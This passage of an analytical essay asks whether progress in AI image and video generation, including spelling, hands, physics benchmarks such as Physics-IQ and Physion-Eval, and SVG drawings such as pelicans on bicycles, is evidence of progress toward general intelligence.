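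**Garbled lettering.** Shane described BigGAN's letters as a "strange unearthly script" alongside accurate textures. In AI Weirdness, she suggested that the script might come from the network combining the many alphabets in its training images. BigGAN drew plausible strokes but not plausible words, as one would expect from a model that learns local structure first. For DALL-E 2, Ramesh and colleagues suspected an additional cause, that CLIP's embeddings did not encode spelling precisely. The program also received its captions in chunks of several letters, which hid the spelling further. In *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (2022), Liu, Garrette and colleagues gave an image generator a text encoder that reads individual characters. The generator then spelled rare words much better, but this repair does not help a model draw hands.

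Google's Imagen used a language model trained only on text as its text encoder, and Google found that enlarging the encoder improved the pictures more than enlarging the part that draws them. The better pictures were therefore evidence of progress in language models, although one could have measured that progress directly by testing the language models. In March 2025 OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, a model trained on text and images together, and legible signs and menus became common in generated images. In 2026 the leading systems usually spell short texts correctly, and most of the remaining errors are in small or dense print.

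A common explanation for bad hands in generated images is that training photographs often show hands small or with some fingers hidden. Aithal and colleagues tested this by training a model on 5,000 clear photographs of hands against a white background. It still drew hands with missing or extra fingers, so hidden fingers can't be the whole explanation. Their training set was tiny by commercial standards, which probably makes the problem look worse than it is in large systems. But Fu and colleagues found that changes in sampling affected finger counts in much the same way in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a widely available model trained on far more data.

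The masks in Fu and colleagues' experiment are a clear case of repair. They are silhouettes of hands, so they help the model learn about hands, but someone would have to supply new silhouettes for bicycle wheels. Aithal and colleagues instead left the model unchanged and tried to filter out its bad hands. A diffusion model predicts the finished picture as it works, and they found that this prediction kept fluctuating late in the process when a hand was going to come out wrong. On a small set of images that they had labeled themselves, a cutoff on this fluctuation removed 80% of the bad hands and kept 81% of the good ones.

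Checking can also draw on a broader ability, because a system that can recognize and correct what is wrong with a draft can use that skill on more than hands. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, released in November 2025, makes draft images to test a composition before producing the final one. Six-fingered hands are now uncommon in pictures from the leading systems, but a finished picture doesn't show whether the system got the hand right the first time, corrected it, or selected it from several attempts.

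**Attributes on the wrong object.** DALL-E 2 had trouble drawing a red cube on a blue one, partly because of CLIP and partly because of its training data. Captions on the web seldom say which object is red or what is on top of what, since people can see that for themselves. For DALL-E 3, Betker, Goh and colleagues trained a program to write detailed descriptions of the training images, and the image generator then followed prompts much more closely (*Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, 2023). This fix is more general than the masks, because detailed captions help with any object they describe. OpenAI said that GPT-4o could handle 10 to 20 objects in one picture, while other systems struggled with 5 to 8. As of 2026, image generators can handle two colored cubes and most prompts like those in a well-known 2022 bet, but long lists of objects and relations can still produce mix-ups.

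### The resemblance to dreams

A bolder argument is that the uncanny look is itself informative. Generated images from the DeepDream and GAN years resemble dreams and drug-induced hallucinations. Shane was "pretty sure" that clocks in her dreams looked like BigGAN's. The human visual system produces dreams and hallucinations when ordinary input does not constrain it. If a machine produces images that look the same, perhaps it computes as the visual system does, and viewers find the images uncanny because they recognize this.

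DeepDream, which Google engineers published in 2015, uses a network trained to classify images. It repeatedly alters a picture to increase the activity in one of the network's layers. If part of a cloud weakly activates the features for a dog's face, the alteration makes that part more doglike, which activates the features more strongly. Some neuroscientists explain hallucinations similarly, as perception in which the brain's expectations outweigh the evidence from the eyes.

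Keisuke Suzuki, Anil Seth and colleagues at the University of Sussex tested this resemblance in *A Deep-Dream Virtual Reality Platform for Studying Altered Perceptual Phenomenology* (2017). They processed panoramic videos of natural scenes with DeepDream and showed them to volunteers through a headset. The volunteers' questionnaire answers about what they saw resembled those of people who had taken psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms. In a second experiment, the videos did not produce the distorted sense of time that people often report in altered states. The researchers called their method biologically plausible and presented it as a way to study hallucinations without drugs.

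These experiments show that the pictures resemble at least some visual aspects of a psychedelic experience. They don't show that the network and the brain produce these effects in the same way, because the volunteers' brains were responding to a video. A film shot through a smeared lens can also give a good impression of being drunk, but that isn't evidence that the lens works like a drunk person's brain.

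In *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026) offer much better evidence of a shared mechanism. They built a model of the primary visual cortex, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, that is mathematically equivalent to a very simple diffusion model. After they trained it to remove noise from natural images, its internal connections resembled those in the cortex that link neurons tuned to similar orientations. It completed broken contours, as people do, and removed noise nearly as well as a standard diffusion network. So it is reasonable to suspect that image generators and the visual brain have something in common. But the similarity is in early vision, and the evidence for it comes from comparing connections and contour completion, where both systems work well, rather than from the uncanny look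 of generated images.

The look is weak evidence because many different processes produce it. DeepDream amplifies what a classifier detects, while BigGAN turns random numbers into a picture in a single pass. Kamb and Ganguli's formula only compares patches, with no trained network, and it still draws trousers with three legs. If a machine that works nothing like a brain is about as likely to make dreamlike errors as one that works like a brain, the likelihood ratio of those errors is close to 1. Clocks may also go wrong in dreams for a different reason than in BigGAN, which Shane says has trouble counting things such as watch hands.

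Even if the resemblance did reflect shared visual processing, that wouldn't imply that the model is close to general intelligence. Macaques have a visual cortex much like ours, and they can't do most of the intellectual tasks that people can. A defender of the argument could reply with an idea associated with the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, that all parts of the cortex run roughly the same basic procedure. In that case, a machine that had captured the visual part might be close to capturing the rest. This version of the argument would matter for AGI, but it requires the model to share the cortex's general way of learning, and joining up contours in a similar way is far from enough to show that. Favero and colleagues' finding that the same method learns text and images in the same order doesn't rely on a comparison with dreams, and it is better evidence about generality.

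The clocks and hands in newer models' images look much less like the ones in dreams. If the dreamlike look was a sign of brainlike computation, its fading should count as a sign that the models became less like brains while they became far more capable.

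## Does a realistic image show that the model understands the scene?

Pictures from current generators seldom look like dreams, and some generated videos pass for camera footage. Many people conclude that a program must understand a scene to depict it so realistically. Researchers have argued about this since at least February 2024, when OpenAI showed the first videos from Sora, a program that makes short films from written descriptions. OpenAI called such models "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world".

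### The dispute over predicting pixels

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the arguments on both sides. The argument for understanding is that a video model learns by predicting how videos continue, and it can do this better if it represents how objects move, that things fall down, and how juice spreads through water. Training should therefore push the network toward a world model, an internal representation that lets a system predict how a scene will change. Language models are a precedent, since they learned grammar and a great deal more from the equally simple task of predicting the next word.

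Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to Sora by saying that realistic videos do not show an understanding of the physical world. A scene can continue in many plausible ways, and a generator only has to produce one of them. LeCun favors models that predict an abstract description of what comes next and leave out details that nobody can predict, such as the movement of individual leaves. Motamed and colleagues report two further objections. A model can make realistic videos by reproducing patterns that are common in its training data. And a model that only watches videos can't intervene to find out what causes what, as a child does when playing with toys.

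Both sides have kept their positions. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds abstract world models. Researchers at Google DeepMind have argued that video models are becoming general-purpose vision systems, much as language models became general-purpose text systems.

Both sides could accept that a model able to predict every possible video would have to represent physics in some form. They disagree about what a far less accurate model learns from the videos people happen to have filmed. A ball that bounces the wrong way adds little to a model's training error, as does a sixth finger. A model can also continue a familiar scene by imitating similar ones, so a good test needs events that rarely appear in videos.

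### Continuing a real experiment

Motamed and colleagues built such a test, called Physics-IQ. They staged 66 experiments with solid objects, fluids, light, heat and magnets, and filmed each one twice from three angles, producing 396 eight-second videos. In one, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a row of dominoes. The duck should stop the chain reaction, but a model that imitates typical domino videos would probably show the whole row falling.

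The model receives the first three seconds of video, or only the last frame of that clip if it can't take video as input, and generates the next five seconds. Nearly all the models also receive a written description of the scene that doesn't reveal the outcome.

The benchmark compares the generated footage with what really happened. Three of its four measures are overlaps: the area where both videos show movement, divided by the area where either does. The first (A) considers only where things moved, the second (B) where and when, and the third (C) where and how much. The fourth (E) is the average squared difference between pixels. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, write the score as

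score = ⅓ (A/A\* + B/B\* + C/C\*) − (E − E\*),

usually multiplied by 100. The starred values come from comparing the two real takes of each experiment. Even these differ, because of small variations in friction and timing. They overlap by only 0.678 in where things moved and 0.535 in where and when. The formula gives a second real take 100 points, so models don't lose points for this ordinary variation. They can still lose points for a continuation that is physically possible but isn't what happened.

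The table below shows the results for eight models, counting VideoPoet and Lumiere twice each, once with video as input and once with a single frame. The last column comes from a separate test of realism.

| Model | Input | Physics-IQ score | Generated video detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet | Video | 29.5 | 77.3% |
| Lumiere | Video | 23.0 | 86.9% |
| Runway Gen 3 | One frame | 22.8 | 74.8% |
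| VideoPoet | One frame | 20.3 | 77.3–86.9% |
| Lumiere | One frame | 19.0 | 77.3–86.9% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | One frame | 14.8 | 77.3–86.9% |
| Pika 1.0 | One frame | 13.0 | 77.3–86.9% |
| Sora | One frame | 10.0 | 55.6% |

The best score was 29.5 out of 100. Some of the mistakes look like patterns carried over from training data. In a trial run, Lumiere turned a red pool table green, the usual color for pool tables. When a burning match was lowered into a glass of water, Runway Gen 3 added a candle, which the match then lit. Each frame of that video looked fine, but the sequence was impossible. VideoPoet, however, accurately simulated paint smearing across glass.

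### Are realism and physics unrelated?

To measure realism, Motamed and colleagues showed pairs of videos, one real and one generated, to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model that accepts video, and asked it to pick the generated one. Guessing would have been right half the time. Gemini picked out Sora's videos only 55.6% of the time, so Sora was the most realistic of the eight by a wide margin. Sora also had the lowest physics score. Across all eight, the correlation between realism and physics score was r = −0.46 (p = .249), and the researchers concluded that physical understanding is "unrelated to visual realism".

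The negative r must refer to realism rather than detection rate, so the more realistic models tended to do worse on physics. A high detection rate means low realism, and in the table detection rates rise with physics scores, whatever the exact values behind the four ranges. The paper's graph inverts the detection axis so that better models appear higher.

Eight models are too few to say much about the size of this correlation. The usual way to get a confidence interval is to transform r:

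z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = −0.497, with a standard error of 1/√(8 − 3) = 0.447.

Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and transforming back gives a 95% interval from about −0.88 to 0.36. The data are therefore consistent with a strong trade-off between realism and physics, no relation, or a modest positive relation, so the lack of a significant correlation among eight models doesn't show that the two are unrelated. The data count against a strong positive relation, which would be needed to use realism as a measure of physical understanding.

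The negative correlation between realism and physics also depends on including Sora. Among the other seven models, the correlation is between −0.15 and 0.7, depending on the exact values within the ranges.

Sora's low score has at least two causes besides bad physics. Its videos often cut to another camera angle, although the prompt specified a fixed camera, and the overlap measures treat a cut as movement across the whole picture. Motamed and colleagues expected a version that kept the camera still to score substantially better. Sora also received only one frame as input, and the same limit lowered VideoPoet's score by 9.2 points. The comparison may also have been unfair to VideoPoet and Lumiere, the leaders in physics. The researchers skipped the step that enlarges these models' small pictures, which could have made their videos look less realistic than they normally do.

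### An audit of the benchmark

Rädsch and colleagues, advised by two of the original researchers, published an audit of Physics-IQ in June 2026 and refined 57.6% of its samples. They found that 34.8% of the prompts were unclear or wrong, including some that omitted information a viewer would need to predict the outcome. In 29.8% of the videos, something unrelated to the physics moved, such as the grabber that released a falling object. A model would have lost points for keeping the grabber still, even if it predicted the fall perfectly.

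The audit corrected the prompts and rewrote them to suit each model, removed the stray movement from the reference videos, and gave every sample equal weight in the score. It then tested six newer models, each starting from a single frame.

| Model | Original test | Verified test |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |
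| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |

Four of the fifteen pairs of models changed order. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.46. Better prompts alone cut the gap between the best and worst models from 22.7 points to 11.1 under the original scoring. They also doubled Sora 2's score, largely by reducing unwanted camera movement.

Sora 2 also shows how unstable such a score can be. It scored 42.8 in a single run with the original prompts in October 2025, soon after its release, but averaged 12.7 over four runs with the same prompts in April 2026. The pixel error rose more than eightfold, so a change in how the service handled the camera would explain the drop better than a decline in the model's understanding of physics.

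This weakens the evidence for a trade-off between realism and physics, because the first Sora's score of 10.0 was probably too low for similar reasons. The evidence that video models were poor at physics is much less affected, because even with cleaner videos and prompts written to suit them, none of the six models got much above a third of the available points. Rädsch and colleagues did not repeat the realism test, so the correlation on the corrected benchmark is unknown.

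Models given several frames have done much better than that. According to the leaderboard at *physics IQ benchmark*, the model Magi-1 scored 56.0 in April 2025 with video as input, nearly double VideoPoet's score from two months earlier. With a single frame it scored 30.2. In October 2025 researchers raised these scores to 62.6 and 36.9 by generating several continuations with Magi-1 and using a second model, Meta's V-JEPA 2, to choose among them. V-JEPA 2 predicts abstract features of a video instead of pixels, as LeCun recommends.

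This result partly supports both sides of the dispute. A pixel generator got more than halfway to the ceiling by itself, which is hard to explain if it only reproduces familiar patterns. But the generator did not reliably put its best continuation first, and a model of the kind LeCun favors was better at recognizing it.

### Glitches that viewers miss

In *Physion-Eval*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) had people look directly for physical errors in generated videos. The researchers gave five models, including Kling 2.5, Wan 2.2 and Sora 2, the first frame and a caption of each of 2,486 real videos of clear physical events. Ninety annotators with science or engineering degrees examined the 12,718 generated videos, using slow motion when needed. Two annotators judged each video independently, and a third, more senior annotator settled disagreements.

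They found at least one physical glitch in 83.3% of the third-person videos and in 93.5% of the first-person ones, which showed people working in kitchens. In one video, a piece of ice sprayed water for no reason and then grew as it melted. The glitches were not mostly trivial: their average severity on a scale from 1 to 5 was 3.1 in third-person videos and 3.3 in first-person ones. Kling 2.5 had the lowest failure rate in third-person videos (73.8%), and Wan 2.2 had the lowest in first-person ones (83.5%).

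These percentages do not apply to generated video in general, because Zhang and colleagues chose scenes in which physics matters and trained people searched them for faults. A video of someone talking in front of a plain wall gives a model far fewer chances to make mistakes.

In a second experiment, which was closer to ordinary viewing, sixteen untrained people watched a mix of real and generated clips and said whether each one looked physically realistic. The researchers had chosen generated clips with clear glitches, but viewers still judged many of them realistic. Depending on the model, viewers judged real third-person clips realistic only 25 to 37 percentage points more often than glitchy ones. For first-person clips, the difference was 48 to 62 points.

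Suppose viewers accepted 90% of the real clips. They would then have accepted between 53% and 65% of the glitchy third-person clips. Finding a third-person clip physically realistic would therefore give a likelihood ratio of only 1.4 to 1.7 in favor of its being free of glitches. A viewer who started at even odds would end up 58% to 63% sure that the clip had no glitches.

Language models did even worse. The best of the ten that Zhang and colleagues tested separated real from glitchy clips by 19.1 points in the third-person setting and 9.8 in the first-person one. This matters for the correlation in Physics-IQ because a language model judged realism there. In the 2026 version of their paper, Motamed and colleagues explain that they did not use such models to judge physics because the models were not yet sensitive enough to violations of it. Such a model will rate a video as realistic even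 if its physics is absurd, which tends to hide any positive relation between realism and correct physics. Human judges, who notice more of the glitches, might have produced a different correlation.

### Understanding the layout of a scene

Understanding a scene includes knowing what is in it, how it is arranged and what will happen next. Image generators are much better at the first two than at the third. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) started with Google's Nano Banana Pro (also known as Gemini 3 Pro Image) and trained it further on its usual data mixed with a small number of vision exercises. They called the resulting model Vision Banana.

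Vision Banana gives its answers as pictures. When asked to mark a skateboard in pure yellow, it redraws the photograph as a colored map, and a simple program then picks out the yellow pixels. When it estimates distance, each color stands for a number of meters. None of its training exercises came from the benchmarks in the table, and the specialist systems listed there were not trained on those benchmarks either.

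| Task | Vision Banana | Best specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling every pixel in street scenes (higher is better) | 69.9 | 65.2 |
| Outlining each object separately (higher is better) | 47.5 | 24.6 |
| Estimating distance (higher is better) | 0.929 | 0.918 |
| Estimating which way surfaces face (average error, lower is better) | 18.9° | 19.6° |

Specialist models trained on a benchmark's own data are still ahead, with one scoring 84.2 on the street scenes. A language model also helped Vision Banana outline objects. Even so, an image generator matched or beat some programs built to analyze images, and it still generated images about as well as before. People preferred its pictures to the original Nano Banana Pro's in 53.5% of comparisons, and its edits in 47.8%.

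Gabeur and colleagues conclude that the original generator already had this knowledge and that the exercises mostly taught it an answer format. That is plausible, given how few exercises there were. But the knowledge may not have come from learning to draw. Nano Banana Pro is built on Gemini 3 Pro, which also learned to interpret images, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two kinds of learning. A generator trained only on pictures would be a cleaner test. Still, this is the best evidence that a system capable of very realistic images represents the depth and shape of what it draws.

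### Tasks outside the training objective

Google DeepMind makes its case for video models in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025). "Zero-shot" means the model received neither training for the task nor worked examples. The researchers gave Veo 3, Google's video generator, a starting image and a written instruction, then checked whether the resulting video solved the task. They tried 62 tasks twelve times each, including showing which objects float, taking objects off a pile in an order that keeps it standing, and rolling a burrito. They counted any success rate above zero as a sign of the ability, which is generous because one success in twelve can be luck.

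Seven other tasks had proper measurements. The table shows the best of ten attempts for each task except the visual analogies, where the model had only one attempt.

| Task | Veo 3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing edges | 0.77 | 0.90 for a specialist |
| Separating objects from each other | 0.74 | 0.73 for Nano Banana, an image generator |
| Lining up the right number of animals | 93% | About chance for Veo 2 |
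| Solving a 5 × 5 maze | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |
| Analogies involving reflection or rotation | Below chance | Chance is 33% |

Veo 2 came out only about half a year before Veo 3, so the improvement was fast. But allowing ten attempts makes both models look more reliable than they are. If attempts are independent, a model that solves a maze one time in seven will solve it at least once in ten tries about 79% of the time. On the analogies, guessing would have been right a third of the time, so a score below that means Veo 3 was consistently applying some wrong rule.

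On tasks that involved completing a symmetrical pattern, single-attempt success rates differed by 40 to 64 percentage points between the best and worst prompts. Wiedemer and colleagues infer that their results understate what the model can do. However, a language model rewrites prompts before Veo receives them, and it may have solved some of the puzzles, such as the Sudokus. The researchers found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes and symmetry tasks from the image alone, so the video model probably solved those itself.

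Others have since extended the method. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) reports that video models outlined organs in CT scans and forecast later phases of a scan. Medical scans look very different from the cinematic footage these models are built to produce, so the results are harder to explain as imitation of common videos.

The most recent work from the same group tests whether video models can pick up a new rule. Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *Video models are in-context learners*, invented a way of scrambling colors that was unlikely to be in anyone's training data. If r, g and b are the amounts of red, green and blue in a pixel, from 0 to 255, then

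new red = 255 − b, new green = g, new blue = (r + 128) mod 256.

They described the rule in words to Gemini Omni 1.1, a newer Google model, and asked it to apply the rule to a picture. The result was about as far from the right answer as the unaltered picture. Adding one worked example reduced the error in 31 of the 32 prompt arrangements they tried, and four examples reduced it further in 28 of them. Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5, a video model from ByteDance, also improved with examples on most of the other tasks, although neither matched specialist systems.

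Language models became so widely useful partly because they can learn from examples in a prompt. Video models can do this too, which supports the view that they learn more than familiar patterns. The gains were smallest on the tasks closest to reasoning. Five examples made no clear difference on a set of 50 visual reasoning tasks. When the models had to show which of three containers a rolling ball would land in, two or three examples helped, but more made the predictions worse. Some of the benefit may also come from showing the model what the answer should look like, since an example of the output alone helped with the colors nearly as much as a complete input-output pair.

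Hochlehnert and colleagues also tested a video model, Wan 2.1, without asking it to generate anything. They gave it the beginning of a scene and measured the probability it assigned to three possible continuations, each from a different camera position. It assigned the highest probability to the correct one 99.49% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Its successor, Wan 2.2, produced at least one physical glitch in 90.3% of the third-person videos in Physion-Eval. The two tests are very different, and picking a camera position is surely easier than simulating melting ice. But they suggest that a finished video can look right when the model has the physics wrong, or contain an obvious error when the model represents much of the scene correctly.

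## Does progress in images track progress in general ability?

A generator could represent every scene it draws and still be useless at everything else. Etzioni may have been right that better pictures do not bring AGI closer, but they could still be a sign that it is getting closer if the things that improve pictures also improve the rest of AI.

### Shared causes

Image and language models have a lot in common. Most large ones now use transformers, a neural network design that relies heavily on attention. They train on the same kinds of chips, often at the same companies and with the same investors' money, and both improve with more data and computing power. Some recent systems combine the two. The model in *Multimodal Flow* (2026) uses the same attention layers for text and images and keeps only some of its other layers separate. *Let Vision-Language Models Generate Images through Their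 Representations* (2026) describes a single model that answers questions about pictures, generates them and edits them.

If a company doubles its computing power, its image and text models should both improve, so someone who sees only the images can reasonably guess that the text has improved too. The guess fails when the images improved for a reason specific to images. Detailed training captions made DALL-E 3 much better at following prompts, but they would not have helped a program that proves theorems.

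Two abilities can also improve for the same reason without helping each other. *More Than Seeing* (2026) compares matched models trained with and without visual content. On 15 text benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, logic and coding, the two versions had nearly the same average score at every size, while larger models of both kinds scored much higher. The versions trained with visual content did somewhat better at coding and commonsense reasoning. The experiment tested learning from images, and learning to generate them might have different effects.

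Some evidence suggests that training a model to draw improves its vision. In *PixelBench*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to reconstruct images as grids of colored pixels, alongside its usual training tasks. As few as 1,000 of these examples raised its average score across 16 benchmarks. But all 16 mainly tested vision, so the result is little evidence about mathematics or planning.

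### Do AI models' abilities rise together?

Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. According to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a single common factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human scores. Krakauer applied the same analysis to AI, treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) applies it to a public leaderboard of language models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers more models, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a wider range of tasks.

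Most of these analyses look for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. If every pair of K benchmarks had the same correlation r, that sum would capture

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K.

Zhu's 12 benchmarks had an average rank correlation of 0.79. Putting that into the formula gives 81%, close to the 79.4% that Zhu found.

| Study | Models compared | Benchmarks | Variance explained by one factor | Image generation included? |
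|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | No |
| Zhu | 96 (some are settings of the same model) | 12 | 79.4% | No |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% | No |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Drawn from a set of 39 | About half | Not among the main ones |

The share of variation in scores that a common factor explains is lowest in the analysis with the most varied tasks, which include playing games, operating a computer and answering questions about videos. Missing scores and differences in method also affect these figures, but one would expect a common factor to explain less as the tests become less alike. Adding tests of image generation might lower the share further.

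Much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from differences in when the models were released. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warns that the figure depends on which models were tested. One of the benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank the newer of those two higher. Zhu found that release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the common factor. Removing the effect of date from every score reduced that factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no real drop.

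When Krakauer compared models within shorter periods, one factor explained 92% of the variance in scores on four benchmarks among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. The drop could mean models had become more specialized, since companies had started training some of them specifically for reasoning. But the later figure comes from only four models, and with so few, even unrelated scores can produce a large common factor.

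Image quality has also risen in most years since 2014, so it would correlate with benchmark scores even if the two were unrelated. A convincing study would check whether, among models released at about the same time, those that generate better images also do better on other tasks. These studies don't do that, partly because dedicated image generators can't answer mathematics questions. Zhu had to exclude the leaderboard's one test that includes images because too few models had been tested on it. The test closest to drawing in Epoch AI's analysis is CadEval, in which models write code for three-dimensional objects. Its weight in the common factor (0.24) is about the same as that of SWE-bench Verified (0.23), which tests models on fixing software.

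Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all kinds of tasks, so raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and companies improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. A better picture would be a sign that the underlying ability had grown if the world is deep, but mostly a sign that a company had spent money on pictures if it is contingent.

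Epoch AI leans slightly toward the contingent world because of a second, smaller factor in the data. Models that score high on it are good at long tasks with software but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024 and 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) similarly reports that a single capability score predicts benchmark results well, although models specialize. Skill with images may also consist of several abilities. In *MMMG* (2025), which tested ten systems on a variety of image tasks, more than 80% of task pairs were less correlated than two popular image benchmarks are with each other.

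### Was drawing easier than it looked?

In his 2017 essay on fire alarms, Yudkowsky gave a reason to discount AI's early successes. People are unsure how much intelligence a task requires and how easily a program can get around the hard part. The first impressive tasks AI manages will therefore tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated.

Suppose experts believe that five tasks each require 100 units of general ability, when they really require 40, 70, 100, 130 and 160. The experts are right on average. But AI can do the first task once it reaches 40 units, and anyone who trusts the experts will conclude that it has reached 100. The success is evidence about AI's ability, but also evidence that the task was easier than the experts believed. The bias eventually reverses. When AI can do the last task, it has reached 160, and anyone who still relies on the original estimates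 will underestimate it.

Yudkowsky used chess as his example of an easy task. Some people had thought a program would need something like general intelligence to become world champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions and scoring them with rules specific to chess. In Yudkowsky's view, this mostly showed that a program could play chess without techniques that generalize easily.

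He drew a different lesson from AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a top professional at Go in 2016. Its neural networks had learned from human games and from self-play. He thought the win showed mainly that existing, fairly general techniques went further than people expected, and less that Go was easy. He did not claim that those techniques would scale to AGI, or that anyone could tell whether a win at Go meant AGI was ten years away.

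Epoch AI uses AlphaGo to illustrate the contingent world because the program could only play Go. Yudkowsky was impressed by how general the method behind it was. Both are right, and the same distinction between the method and the finished program applies to image generators.

The method behind DALL-E 2 was general, like AlphaGo's. Nobody programmed it with rules about horses or spacesuits, and researchers have since used diffusion to make video and text. The finished program was narrow, since it could draw an astronaut on a horse but could not answer a question about space travel. Part of its success was closer to Deep Blue's, because at least some of what looks like imagination in a picture can be produced by simpler means. Kamb and Ganguli's formula imitates small image generators quite closely just by matching patches.

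The astronaut was therefore some evidence that general methods were working, but weaker evidence than it would have seemed to someone who assumed that only a mind could draw it. The selection argument is weaker against AI as a whole in 2026, because AI has since learned to do so many other difficult tasks, but it can still explain why making pictures was among the first.

### Unicorns, otters and pelicans

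An image model outputs pixels, or numbers that another network turns into pixels. A language model can instead draw by writing code that an ordinary program turns into shapes. To put a horn on a unicorn's head, the language model has to work out the coordinates of both, often without seeing the result. Being able to produce realistic fur doesn't help with this. A crude drawing made with code can therefore be better evidence of general ability than a photorealistic image, although it is far less likely to seem uncanny.

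The most famous example is in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), in which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft examined an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that had learned only from text. They asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams in scientific papers. It produced a recognizable animal out of simple shapes, and its unicorns improved over a month while OpenAI was still refining the model. The researchers also removed the horn from the code and asked GPT-4 to put it back, which required it to work out which shape was the head. They took results like these, along with tests in subjects such as mathematics and law, as signs of an early form of general intelligence.

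In his newsletter One Useful Thing, business professor Ethan Mollick repeats the main argument for taking the unicorn seriously as evidence. TikZ is so badly suited to drawing animals that very little code for doing so exists, which means the model probably did not copy its drawing. Gary Marcus objected in 2023 that OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so outsiders could not check this. They also couldn't repeat the experiment on the same version of the model, and a handful of drawings can't show how often it succeeds. Even an original unicorn would not satisfy Chollet, who argues that enough training can produce skill at particular tasks without any general ability to reason. The horn test does suggest that GPT-4 had some idea of how the parts of its drawing fit together, which is interesting in a model that had never seen a picture but is far from general intelligence.

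Mollick tests image models, language models and video generators by asking for an otter on a plane using wifi. Midjourney, an image model, produced melted fur in early 2022, an otter with too many fingers by the end of that year, a photorealistic otter with a strange keyboard in 2023, and excellent photorealism by 2025. He picked the best of four images each time. GPT-4's otter in TikZ was worse than its unicorn. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model from 2025, did much better, although it took the prompt literally and sat the otter on the wing. Mollick concludes that such models reason about spatial relationships from scratch. The otters are good evidence that both kinds of drawing improved quickly, but they can't show how a model worked out where to put the shapes.

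The programmer Simon Willison asks new language models to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". SVG is a text format that describes a picture as lines and shapes. He started the test as a joke, but the more useful models mostly drew better pelicans. That changed in April 2026, when Willison compared two models released on the same day. Qwen, an Alibaba model that he ran on his own computer, drew the bicycle frame correctly, while Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.7 got it wrong twice. Willison also preferred Qwen's drawing of a flamingo on a unicycle. He very much doubted that Qwen was the more powerful or useful model, and wrote that "even that loose connection to utility has been broken". In November 2026, he found that giving Muse Ember, a cheap model from Meta, more time to reason did not reliably improve its pelicans, which were about as good as those from a model that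 costs 40 times as much.

If a company trained its models to draw pelicans on bicycles, those drawings could improve without a matching gain in general ability. Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, argues that the company would get caught, because he would test the same model on other animals and vehicles. Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, ran a larger version of this test, collecting 1,008 drawings of eight animals on six vehicles from seven models. A language model scored the drawings, and pelicans on bicycles ranked 42nd out of the 48 combinations. After adjusting for the difficulty of each combination, no model drew pelicans on bicycles clearly better than its other drawings would predict. The estimates were imprecise, so a small advantage could have gone unnoticed.

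The experiment could not detect whether a company had trained its models to draw in SVG generally, which Castillo says Google does openly, because this would improve every combination at once. Such training would be legitimate and would make the models better at drawing, but it would also make their drawings a worse guide to their other abilities.

### Measurements of the link

*MaLiang-Harness* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the general ability of 11 language models with their ability to draw pictures in code. Each model received 50 prompts and software for writing drawing code, inspecting the result and revising it. The share of prompts for which a model produced a good picture had a rank correlation of 0.65 with its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and working as an agent.

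Eleven models give only a rough estimate of the correlation. The 95% interval would run from about 0.1 to 0.9 if the models were an independent sample, but they are not fully independent because they come from just three companies. Part of the correlation may also reflect coding skill, which both measures reward.

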